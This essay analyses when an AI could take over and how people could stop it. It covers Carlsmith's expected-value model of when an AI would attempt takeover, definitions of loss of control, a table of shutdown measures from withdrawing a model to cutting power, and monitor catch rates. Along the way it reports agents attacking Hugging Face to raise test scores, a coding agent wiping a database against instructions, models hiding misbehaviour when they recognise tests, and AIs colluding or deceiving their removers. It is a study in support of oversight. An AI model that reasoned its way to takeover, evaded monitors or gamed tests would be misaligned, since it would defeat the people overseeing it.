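In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a line between two periods. Before the line, the AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals. After it, the AI "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". An AI that could resist changes to its goals but could not yet kill everyone seems to belong to neither period.

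The book's line is mainly about testing. Researchers can test alignment methods only on AI systems that could not yet win, but the methods have to work on systems that could. The book's online material compares this to making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country. You could first test him as mock dictator of your town, but you would learn little from his good behaviour there about what he would do with an army, because the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the job.

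Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, disputes this picture in *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He expects a long series of models rather than a single "Game Day", with each model somewhat more capable than the last and given more responsibility in the real world. To extend the comparison, Bob would be an intern, then a manager, then an actual mayor, and then the governor of a province. The book's danger could arrive without warning only if every Bob hid his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at his other tasks, which Barak finds highly unlikely. He expects progressively larger failures that people could learn from, though he does not assume that they will. If things go badly, he thinks, it will be because people "had many shots and missed them all".

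In the discussion that followed, defenders of the book replied that even a gradual approach to the line still requires crossing it. Aligning one superhuman AI will not save you if you fail with a more capable one the next year. Another commenter took a middle position, arguing that a change of environment need not matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and that it takes further argument to show that this change does.

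Greenblatt described a case in which studying the problem early would be hard. In this case, AIs above a capability level X can reliably hide their intentions, takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level Y, and the AIs are loyal enough to one another to wait until then. Researchers could then study only schemers below X, but their methods would have to work at Y. He called this case relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible. Barak accepted that scheming and collusion are among the harder things to study, but thought that studying current and upcoming models could provide useful insights.

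One of Barak's co-authors on a study of scheming was more worried about a false sense of progress. As models get better at recognising tests, the misbehaviour researchers observe may fall to zero while the underlying problem remains. Kokotajlo told Barak that he too expected fairly continuous progress, but thought it would be so fast that people would not catch several AIs taking over a company's data centre before one succeeded permanently.

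The incidents of summer 2026, which came after this exchange, are the kind of visible failure that Barak expected. They are weaker evidence that a takeover attempt would be visible, because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were after test scores, and an AI planning to take over would have far more reason to hide. The two sides agree on more than it might seem, since Barak accepts that if AI models become deeply integrated into infrastructure and then all act maliciously at once, they could cause damage up to human extinction. A review of the book in Lawfare treats both whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity and what happens before the first superhuman AI as open questions.

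### An AI may try before it is likely to win

Whether people get a warning depends partly on when a hostile AI would choose to act. Carlsmith has set out what a rational AI would need in order to seek takeover. It must be able to make plans and stick to them, and it must consider plans that involve taking over. It must also care about some outcome in the world that lies far enough ahead for a takeover to help bring it about. Its incentives then depend on five things:

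- how satisfied it would be with its best peaceful option
- how much it would value the world after a successful takeover
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing
- how likely it thinks it is to succeed
- how bad it thinks failure would be

Carlsmith assumes that the AI weighs these in roughly the way someone calculates an expected value. In a simple version, let B be the value of the best peaceful option, S the value of success, F the value of failure, C the cost the AI attaches to the necessary actions, and p its estimated chance of success. It will try if

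p × S + (1 − p) × F − C > B,

or, rearranged, if

p > (B + C − F) / (S − F).

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| The AI's situation | B | S | F | C | Tries if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content with its work | 95 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Expects its developer to replace it soon | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Expects replacement, dislikes deceiving people | 10 | 100 | 0 | 30 | 40% |
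| Expects replacement, dreads failure | 10 | 100 | −100 | 0 | 55% |

Under the 10% convention, a takeover-capable AI has more than a 90% chance of success. Only the contented AI in the table would wait for odds that high. The AI that expects to be replaced and has no other reservations would try as soon as it had a 10% chance, when humans would still be very likely to stop it. It has little to lose by trying, and if it waits, its developer may build a stronger AI with different goals.

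Staying below the takeover-capable line is therefore not enough for safety, especially as more than one AI might attempt a takeover. If ten AIs each tried once with a 10% chance of success, and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65%. Real attempts would not be independent, because a failed one might frighten people into stopping the others and might also teach the next AI what to avoid.

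The same reasoning can make takeover attempts seem less likely. Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith points out that this makes sense only if the AI risks and gives up almost nothing by trying. Even a 1% chance that people would shut the AI down and destroy its paperclip would make the plan much less appealing. He thinks the classic arguments for AI risk depend heavily on the assumption that AIs will be able to take over very easily and in many different ways. If takeover is harder, the details of what the AI wants matter much more.

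A commenter on Carlsmith's essay added that an AI might do well by selling its labour and buying what it wants, without the losses and risk of a fight. In the formula, giving AIs lawful ways to get what they want raises B, so they would need a higher chance of success before they would rebel. This would not help against an AI that wanted something no lawful arrangement could give it.

The relevant probability is the AI's own estimate, which could be wrong, and testers might try to distort it. A commenter on Barak's post imagined an AI whose chance of success rises by one percentage point a day, and which will act when it believes that chance has reached 23%. If testers can make it overestimate by five points, it will act on day 18, when its real chance is 18%. They would catch it earlier, but at an 18% risk of losing everything, and the commenter was not sure what they could usefully do next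 if the AI failed. Barak objected that there will be many copies of each AI and several companies with similar models, so some of the copies that tried to escape might be caught even if every copy calculated correctly.

### Loss of control

Governments and regulators more often refer to "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, noted that this wording left it unclear whether a very costly recovery would count. Under the 2026 definition, it does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps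 the phrase "no clear path".

Some definitions are much broader. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues observe that a model that cheats on a test could meet this definition, since its user cannot reliably direct it to do the task. They also mention a coding system that wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a similarly broad definition, under which developers have lost control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI's behaviour. Broad definitions are useful for recording early failures, but a regulator who treated every such failure as an emergency would soon lose credibility. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the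 more basic objection that people who write about losing control often do not explain what having it would mean.

Stix and colleagues separate three degrees of loss of control. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. *Strict* loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, such as human extinction. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost, and four of those ended in extinction.

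They then placed the 12 scenarios on a graph of severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) against persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They set the border between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted figure from a US government assessment of which cyberattacks count as national-level events.

The graph is less informative than it looks because the researchers had no separate figures for persistence and used each scenario's estimated cost for both axes. The scenarios therefore fall along a diagonal by construction, and a short but very expensive failure would look as persistent as a slow one that nobody could reverse. The researchers also left human disempowerment out of scope because it was too uncertain. As a result, a permanent takeover that left everyone alive and comfortable has no obvious place among the three degrees,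 even though it is one of the main things a takeover threshold should catch.

Stix and colleagues do have a concept that is much closer to takeover-capable AI, which they call a "state of vulnerability". Society is in this state when advanced AI systems have, or could acquire, enough capabilities, resources and permissions to cause loss of control if something triggers it. Like takeover-capability, a state of vulnerability can exist when nothing has gone wrong. It is broader, because the trigger could be a malfunction without misalignment and the result need not be a takeover. Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach this state unless it manages the pressures to use AI in high-stakes work. Society would then have to prevent a trigger indefinitely.

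According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require an AI with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. The environment includes how critical the systems around the AI are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. Takeover-capability combines capabilities with environment and assumes the propensity.

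Definitions also differ over whether people can lose control by giving it away. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. In *passive* loss of control, people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. The Singapore Consensus covers both, and Gruetzemacher counts overdependence as an accidental loss of control if people lose survival skills or can no longer agree to switch the systems off. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, earlier writers mostly treated loss of control as a threshold that an AI has either crossed or not. The paper also describes a slower process of drift and growing dependency. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, therefore uses warning levels from 0 to 5. A graded scale suits gradual change, but someone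 still has to decide at which level to act.

### Three cases

Three invented cases show where the thresholds disagree.

In one hypothetical case, a rival government has stolen a very capable model and runs it in underground data centres with their own power supply. So far the model appears to follow its new operators' instructions. Other countries have similarly capable models.

*The weak AI.* A simple model processes payments, schedules hospital staff and helps balance the electricity grid across a whole country. It cannot carry out a plan of more than a few steps, but nobody could replace it quickly.

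*The isolated AI.* A model that outperforms human experts at everything runs in a data centre with no network connection. A few dozen trained staff read what it writes, and guards outside can cut the power.

| Threshold | Stolen model | Weak AI | Isolated AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans very unlikely to stop it | Yes, if its operators would not act | No | No, while the isolation holds |
| Greenblatt's first definition | Probably | Probably not | Probably |
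| Greenblatt's revised definition | Yes, if it or its operators could take over despite intervention | No | No, while the isolation holds |
| Theft would be catastrophic | Probably | No | Probably |
| Uncontrolled power-seeking would be catastrophic | Probably | Probably not | Probably |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Probably not, while others have similar models | No | No, while the isolation holds |
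| Point of no return | Possibly past | Possibly past | Possibly past |
| Before or after | After, if it could win by itself | Before | Before, while the isolation holds |
| Loss of control (2026 safety report) | No | Arguably, in the passive sense | No |
| Deviation, bounded or strict | None yet | None until it fails | None yet |

The stolen model is not an example of loss of control under the 2026 safety report's definition, because the rival government still controls it. Whether the model is takeover-capable depends mainly on that government's officials, who are among the humans who might stop it. Foreigners could warn them that the model was hostile, but the officials might well think this was a trick to make them give up a valuable weapon. If the officials would probably ignore such warnings, and their rivals would not risk war by bombing the data centres, the model may be takeover-capable.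 Greenblatt's revised definition could apply even if the model was perfectly obedient, since the government might use it to overpower everyone else.

The weak AI is not takeover-capable, even though people would be very unlikely to switch it off. Stopping an AI means leaving it with no realistic route to takeover, and this one has no such route to begin with. Loss of control in the passive sense describes the country's situation better, because taking back the work would be extremely costly. The country might also be past the point of no return if, as in Kokotajlo's example, the money that weak AIs make has ended any chance of restricting stronger ones. A routine upgrade could also make the country much more vulnerable, because a very capable replacement would immediately have the access and the dependence that the weak model had built up over years.

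Whether the isolated AI is takeover-capable depends almost entirely on its isolation. A hostile version of the model would have to persuade a member of staff to help it, hide something harmful in its written work, or find a flaw in the building's equipment. If the staff and guards would probably notice and cut the power, it is not takeover-capable despite its skills. The theft test is especially useful here because it reveals what would happen if someone carried the weights out of the building, a danger that the present arrangements hide. In Kokotajlo's nearly identical case of a confined superhuman AI, it was already too late because other developers were about to release their own. The owner would also face pressure to connect the model to the internet, since a model that can only write to a few dozen people earns much less than a connected one.

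## What humans could switch off, from one model to the internet

Guards can stop an isolated AI by cutting the power to one building. If the AI already serves millions of customers, people would have to choose among measures that reach further and do more damage. The times in this table are rough judgements, and the last column applies only if people carry out each measure completely.

| Measure | Who could order it | How quickly | What it breaks | Which AI it would still stop |
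|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Its developer, or a government acting through the developer | Hours | Work that depends on that model | One that can act only through services its developer controls |
| Cut its network access | Developer, cloud provider | Minutes to hours | Other services on the same machines | One whose copies are all on those machines |
| Close the company's data centres | Developer, owners of the buildings, government | Hours to days | Everything else running in the buildings | One with no working copies elsewhere |
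| Halt large-scale computing in a country | National government | Days or longer | Online services of banks, hospitals and shops | One that needs large data centres and has none abroad |
| Cut internet access | A government within its own country; nobody for the whole world | Hours in a country with central control | Payments, trade, communication | One that needs outside connections to spread or coordinate |
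| Cut the power | Government, grid operators | Minutes to days | Hospitals, water, food supply | One with no electricity supply of its own |

Leaders would find the measures further down the table harder to order, because they would weigh the damage from each one against the damage they expected from the AI. While they hesitate, the AI may move beyond the reach of the milder measures. Stopping it therefore does the least damage early on, when the evidence against it is likely to be weakest.

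### Withdrawing a model

Anthropic carried out the US order of June 2026 within hours. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and about seven hours later Kahn reported that both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were offline. The company cut off everyone, not only foreigners, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Mythos 5, the more powerful model, returned only to US organisations that the government had approved, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

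The government acted on evidence Anthropic considered thin. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said officials had described the problem only verbally, and that other public models could find the same software flaws without a bypass. It complied but objected to the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users. This suggests officials may not need much evidence to order a mild measure. They may have been unusually willing in this case, though, since Kahn reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment for a company already in dispute with the Pentagon.

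The order was only a partial test, since the models did nothing to stay online. It also left their weights intact, which let Anthropic restore them within three weeks. With a hostile model, the company would also have to stop using it internally and secure or delete the weights, possibly while users protested at losing a model they liked.

AI companies are working on faster ways to stop their systems. OpenAI changed its emergency procedure after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An AI monitor reads the reasoning that agents write as they work and alerts staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

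OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already studied that attack, and the next one may look different. Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, are less encouraging. Its monitor examined 40 simulated attacks ten times each. It caught eight every time but never caught 20, so checking again would not have helped with half the attacks.

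Customers can also stop an agent themselves. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from the software company Salesforce that blocks the credentials an agent needs to do its work. An operator can halt one request, one agent or an entire company account. A hospital could use this to stop a scheduling agent without waiting for the developer. Salesforce says the block holds even if the agent tries to get around it, but presumably it affects only the accounts and systems the product manages.

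### Cutting connections and closing data centres

If a company no longer trusts a model, it can disconnect the machines running it from the outside world and investigate while they are still on. This preserves evidence that a sudden power cut might destroy. But it also stops any other work those machines were doing for customers, and it comes too late if the model has already reached machines elsewhere.

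Website owners could take a similar precaution against a serious software flaw by limiting access to their sites until a repair was ready. Each owner could act without anyone's permission, and would know which software was at fault and when it was safe to reopen. People disconnecting a hostile AI might not know which systems it had reached, and they couldn't rely on a software update to know when it was safe to reconnect.

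Closing a data centre may require help from another company. Amazon, for instance, is Anthropic's main cloud provider and runs machines that Anthropic's models depend on. Amazon's other customers use the same facilities and would have good reason to object if a whole building were shut down.

In his framework for responding to loss of control, Gruetzemacher treats anything up to closing a single data centre as a local measure. He expects the next step to be much larger, because if closing one facility is not enough, the AI has probably spread or is working with other AIs, and closing two or three is unlikely to be enough either. Officials who plan to escalate gradually may find few useful steps between closing one data centre and acting across a whole country.

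### Halting computing across a country

A government could order every large data centre in the country to stop running AI, or to shut down entirely. No government has yet done this, so nobody knows how long it would take. Officials would need legal authority over the owners, an up-to-date list of facilities and a way to check that the owners had obeyed. The list is easier to keep current if the government has tracked shipments of advanced chips from the beginning.

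Special chips could make the order easier to enforce. In 2024, according to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid operating licence. If the licences expired regularly, officials could halt AI work by refusing to renew them, without shutting down the ordinary servers that banks and hospitals use. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them. It also says countries with access to such chips would need to coordinate so that all cutting-edge AI chips have the mechanism. Licences would not stop chips that companies had already installed without it.

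A halt in one country would stop an AI that needs large data centres and has none abroad. The halt would also stop any friendly AI helping people look for the hostile one, unless officials made exceptions. To make exceptions, officials would have to judge which systems to trust, and the hostile AI may have helped to build some of them.

### Why no single switch turns off the internet

Shutting down the internet would be most useful against an AI that relied on it to spread and to coordinate its copies. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, an analysis for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) concluded that the US probably could not reliably do this alone and at short notice, because the internet has few, if any, central points of failure.

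The internet consists of roughly 200,000 separately run networks that use the border gateway protocol to share which addresses they can reach. A small group of very large networks forms the backbone, and if all of them withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But there is no published list of these networks, and most of them are probably outside the US, so the US government would need many foreign companies to act at the same moment. Automatic monitoring would probably also treat the withdrawal as a fault and start to reverse it.

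The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, is more centralised. It relies on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine based in the US and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. However, the root servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and many other computers store recent answers, so Vermeer expects most lookups to fail only about a day after a shutdown. Names also exist mainly for people's convenience, so losing them might hinder the people looking for a capable AI more than it hindered the AI.

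The remaining option is to disconnect the internet physically. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet to pass traffic, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, but traffic is concentrated in a few of them. According to one estimate, 50–70% of internet traffic in 2016 passed through a group of data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic. But satellites, private links and connections within countries would still work, and he thinks disconnecting everything quickly enough to be useful is physically impossible.

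Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove it without the internet to coordinate their work. Gruetzemacher puts more weight on partial measures because an incomplete network shutdown can still disrupt an AI, but he expects that the AI would probably continue to spread.

Vermeer studied a hard case, in which the AI had spread around the world or was about to. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and anything that required long negotiations with other countries. His results are discouraging for a government that waits until an AI is everywhere and then acts alone, but they apply much less to one that acts while the AI is still in a few known buildings. Vermeer also thinks that planning with other countries beforehand could open up better options.

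### Iran's 87 days offline

A single country can disconnect itself much more thoroughly. Iran did so on 28 February 2026, the day the US and Israel began attacking it. Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company, saw traffic from the country start to drop sharply at about 10:30 a.m. local time, to well under 1% of its previous level. Traffic stayed very low until 26 May, 87 days later. NetBlocks, a monitoring group, counted 2,093 hours offline, according to Ynetnews.

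The Iranian state could shut down the country's internet because international traffic passes through gateways and operators it controls. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) describes a shutdown there as an order to a small number of companies. The country's main addresses remained visible to the rest of the world while the traffic disappeared, which Cloudflare takes as a sign that the authorities used filtering or lists of approved users. A shutdown like this would be harder in a country with many independent connections abroad.

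Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put the shutdown's direct losses at $30–40 million a day and said indirect damage reached $70–80 million a day, according to RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians*. A business group has an interest in a high figure, but the telecommunications minister gave a similar estimate of $35 million a day for the core of the digital economy. At Kolahi's rate, direct losses over all 87 days would have totaled roughly $2.6–3.5 billion. Kolahi also said that between 300,000 and 500,000 people in small internet-dependent businesses were at risk of losing their jobs.

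Iran's leaders accepted these costs for almost three months, which shows that a government can be willing to order a drastic measure. They had used the same measure against protesters in January and already had the controls in place. An elected government might be less willing, particularly if most voters found the AI useful and it had not visibly attacked anyone.

The shutdown was also much less complete than the traffic figures suggest. State-controlled domestic networks still worked, as DW reported, so an AI in an Iranian data centre could have kept running inside the country. The authorities let favoured institutions and individuals stay connected, and later sold access to selected businesses. A spokesman for Iranian guilds, quoted by RFE/RL, said this made little sense because an online shop needs customers who are online too. If the target were an AI, someone would also have to check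 the systems of every hospital or bank that stayed connected.

Ending the shutdown was slow too. Several bodies have a say in Iran's internet policy, including the National Security Council and the Supreme Council for Cyberspace. The government set up a crisis team to reduce what it called the "multiplicity of voices" before the president ordered the restoration, according to DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026). On the first day of the restoration, traffic returned to only 40% of that year's peak. Ten days later the country was still far from fully online, with slow connections and restrictions on many platforms, according to ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026).

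### Cutting the power

In September 2026 an Iranian deputy minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink, a satellite internet service, spread widely, the state would lose its ability to cut the internet and would have to cut the country's electricity in a crisis instead. Digital Impact Lab notes that a blackout would also stop banks, hospitals, water pumps and the state's own work, and that satellite terminals with batteries or generators might stay online. It thinks the statement was mainly meant to discourage people from buying terminals, and found no other official who repeated it. The reasoning still applies to a hostile AI, because as people gain more ways to connect, a government that wants to disconnect everything has to rely on cruder measures.

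Cutting power to one data centre is far less harmful than blacking out a country, but it still takes preparation. Most large data centres have backup generators, so the machines may keep running after the utility cuts the supply. Staff can turn the generators off, but if they refuse or cannot get in, the authorities may have to send other people to do it or wait for the fuel to run out.

Gruetzemacher puts a widespread power cut at the very top of the scale. It would disrupt medical care, food and water, and would probably harm billions of people. He would reserve it for cases where humanity was about to lose control of its future, and would require extremely high confidence in the evidence and approval at the highest political level. He concedes in a footnote that officials may be unlikely to become that confident quickly.

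Vermeer also considered detonating nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics below. At full strength, the pulse could induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small components. But a building with metal siding and no windows would reduce the field about tenfold, and large computing facilities may be well shielded. Nobody can test how well this would work without detonating a weapon.

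The number of weapons is another obstacle. One detonation covers only about 100,000 square kilometres with more than 75% of the maximum field strength, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take

(150 million km² × 0.1) ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 detonations.

The nuclear detonations would have to be spaced out so the atmosphere could recover between them. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake them for a first strike and respond in kind. The electromagnetic pulse would also damage the power and communications that people needed to keep fighting the AI, so it would help only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt them. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the necessary conditions would hold, at least if the pulse has to work worldwide. If officials know where the AI is running, they would probably do better to cut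 the power there.

### Removing the AI before switching things back on

A society cannot leave its networks or power off for long, so people have to remove a hostile AI while it is contained. Gruetzemacher warns that if they relax the restrictions first, they may face the same threat again. The AI may have prepared for this stage, and it may also try to persuade or deceive the people removing it. He suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" and checking them before they return to normal use.

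The most certain method is to keep some restrictions indefinitely or to replace the affected equipment. Replacing a country's computers and networks would be enormously expensive, and after a few quiet weeks people would be tempted to assume the danger had passed. Gruetzemacher doubts anyone would go this far unless the incident had already come close to destroying civilisation.

Defenders could also use AI to find and remove the hostile system. Vermeer discusses a "hunter/killer" AI that would search computers for the rogue AI and delete it, and simpler self-copying programs, which he calls digital vermin, that would use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. Both would have to spread through other people's computers, and both could become problems themselves. A hunter might need as much independence as the rogue AI to beat it, and people might then lose control of the hunter too.

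The defenders would have an important advantage in computing power, because they could give the hunter whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have only the computers it could break into. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown, but calls them highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would use them mainly after containment, because they do not immediately cut off what an AI needs to operate.

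### Deciding in advance who does what

The right response depends on whether the AI is working against people or they have lost control of it by accident. For accidents, such as many AI agents reacting to one another too quickly for humans to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic *circuit-breakers*. Stock exchanges automatically halt trading during a sharp fall, and nuclear reactors automatically shut down when a reading leaves the safe range. People can restart either system once they understand what happened. If a circuit-breaker fails, it should leave the AI disconnected.

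For an adversarial AI, he recommends deliberate *escalation*. Officials would first increase monitoring and isolate particular systems, then shut down networks and computing, and finally power and production. Each step would need approval from more senior people, and the restrictions would stay until someone had verified that the threat was gone. Requiring approval makes a disastrous false alarm less likely, but it takes time. OpenAI's 30-minute rule combines the two approaches, since it pauses a possibly hostile agent by default and lets people investigate afterwards. That works for a pause that causes little disruption inside one company, but an automatic rule that blacked out a country would be much more dangerous.

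Gruetzemacher sorts adversarial cases by how capable the AI is and how deeply it is embedded in important systems. A very capable AI that has only just escaped is extremely dangerous, but for a short time it still depends on computers that people can identify. If people don't shut those computers down in time, they may face an AI that is both capable and entrenched. A swarm of weaker agents spread over many devices is hard to remove because there are so many of them.

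His framework doesn't cover how people would detect an incident and confirm that it was real. For the middle level of measures, he also assumes that the AI depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach, though he says they would have to check this for an adversarial AI. A government could follow the plan and still fail because it began too late or targeted the wrong machines.

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined whether the US government was ready for this kind of emergency. They imagined a company whose AI speeds up its own development until nobody can control it, while some alarmed employees do not know whom in the government to tell. They recommend a hotline staffed by people who understand AI threats, inspectors inside the leading companies, agreed triggers for emergency plans, regular drills, and a clear statement of which agency is responsible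 for what. These measures could save days, which might decide the outcome, though they would not make an AI physically easier to switch off.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise that rehearsed the decision. Participants played the president's most senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for US security and recommend a response. Exercises like this can reveal missing plans and unclear responsibilities, but players do not face the consequences of ordering a blackout.

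Preparation, such as giving hospitals their own power and towns stores of food and medicine, can also reduce the harm a shutdown does and so make leaders more willing to order one. Gruetzemacher adds that a society that could credibly shut down an AI would be better able to deter it from attempting a takeover.

### What AI still needs from people

Humans' strongest advantage is that the most capable AI models need large data centres full of specialised chips. These buildings are hard to hide because they use so much electricity and need cooling, power lines and regular deliveries. They also depend on technicians to replace broken parts, utilities to supply power, and a small number of factories to make the advanced chips.

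Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to function at global scale: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and power. He orders them roughly by how much shutting each one down would harm people, from least to most. Data centres come first, which is encouraging because they are also the easiest to identify. But he notes that an AI might survive locally or regionally with only some of the five.

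An AI that killed or drove away the people who maintain its equipment would eventually stop working unless it had something to replace them. In Vermeer's account, an AI that threatened humanity's existence might be able to survive and function without human maintainers. For that, robots would have to do much more than swap faulty parts in a data centre, because the parts come from factories that need mines, transport and other factories. Until robots can do most of this work, an AI could last only if many people kept working for it.

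People who maintain an AI do not necessarily control it. Technicians will keep replacing parts if they have no reason for suspicion or if their employer tells them everything is fine. The AI's dependence on their labour helps to stop it only if enough of them find out that it is hostile and refuse to work, or if someone with authority orders them to stop. More capable robots would weaken this protection. If robots did the routine maintenance, a strike would matter less, and fewer people would be in the building to notice anything odd or pull a plug.

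Copies in other places make the task harder very quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that the authorities have a 95% chance of shutting down the AI at any one site, and that the sites are independent. Their chance of shutting down every site is then

0.95ⁿ,

where n is the number of sites. With 3 sites this is about 86%, with 20 it is about 36%, and with 100 it is less than 1%. The calculation is too pessimistic if a few surviving copies would have no realistic route to takeover, perhaps because they have too little computing power to do much. It is too optimistic if the first raids warn the remaining copies.

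Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, so a model that now needs a large data centre may later run in an ordinary server room. The authorities would then have many more buildings to search, and electricity use would be a poorer guide to where to look. The same methods would also help the defenders, who would still have the largest data centres and could run far more copies of their own AIs, or stronger ones. If people can tell which systems are trustworthy, this is a reason to keep some of them running during a shutdown.

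An AI could also have human allies, some of whom might not know it was hostile. A company might go to court to keep its best-selling model online. If the ally were a foreign government, as in the earlier case of the stolen model, the data centre would still need electricity and might be easy to find, but shutting it down might require attacking another country.

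## How reliance on AI makes a shutdown less likely

People who are able to shut down an AI must still decide that doing so is worth the cost. A simple rule would be to shut it down if

p × L > C,

where p is the chance of disaster they think they face if the AI keeps running, L is the loss they would avoid, and C is the cost of the shutdown. Rearranging gives the risk above which a shutdown is worthwhile:

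p > C / L.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a shutdown would avoid a loss of $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. A shutdown costing $50 billion is then worthwhile if the risk of that loss is above 0.05%. If society relies on the AI so heavily that shutting it down would cost $10 trillion, the risk has to be above 10%. Officials who put the risk at 2% should order the $50 billion shutdown but not the $10 trillion one, even though the AI is equally dangerous in both cases.

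The rule assumes that the shutdown would certainly work. If it had a 50% chance of working, both thresholds would double, to 0.1% and 20%. People will also disagree about the size of the loss, L. Someone who counts the lives of future generations would put the loss from human extinction far above $100 trillion and would order a shutdown at a much lower risk. A minister might count only the losses in her own country.

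Acting on small risks also means that most shutdowns will be unnecessary. If officials always acted at a risk of 0.05%, and their estimates were accurate, about 1,999 of every 2,000 shutdowns would be false alarms. The policy would still break even, because 2,000 shutdowns at $50 billion each cost $100 trillion, the same as the one disaster they prevent. But few governments would stay in office after several false alarms, so leaders will probably want much stronger evidence than the rule requires.

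Reliance mainly raises C, whereas an AI that persuades officials it is harmless lowers p. Reliance can also slow the decision, and it makes p harder to estimate if people need AI to investigate AI.

### How much the economy depends on AI

A quarter of US business establishments had used AI in the two weeks before they were surveyed by the Census Bureau, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share exceeds 60% among computing and publishing firms. Older figures are not comparable because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, while it now asks about "any business function" (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). In the spring of 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with about 14% of retailers.

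Surveys also show that many workers use AI only occasionally. In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 32% used it at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Daily use was 44% in technology and 29% in finance. In May, among employees whose organisations had adopted AI, 65% said it had made them more productive, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation worked.

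These figures don't show what would happen if the AI disappeared. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group think tank, compares a business whose workers need AI to make what it sells with one that has only automated its customer service. Both count as using AI, but losing it would hurt them very differently.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 57% of the firms that used AI between November 2025 and January 2026 did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help workers with their tasks, and just 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it. National Academies slides on the same survey list production, distribution and sourcing among the functions least likely to use AI. This suggests that most goods would still have been produced and delivered if AI had stopped working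 that winter, though that may have changed since.

The surveys could also understate dependence. A shop that does not use AI may take payments through a bank that relies on it to detect fraud. The headline figures do not show which models businesses use, so they would be the same whether one model had the whole market or ten models had a tenth each. An AI company that relies on a model to guard its computers counts as just one business.

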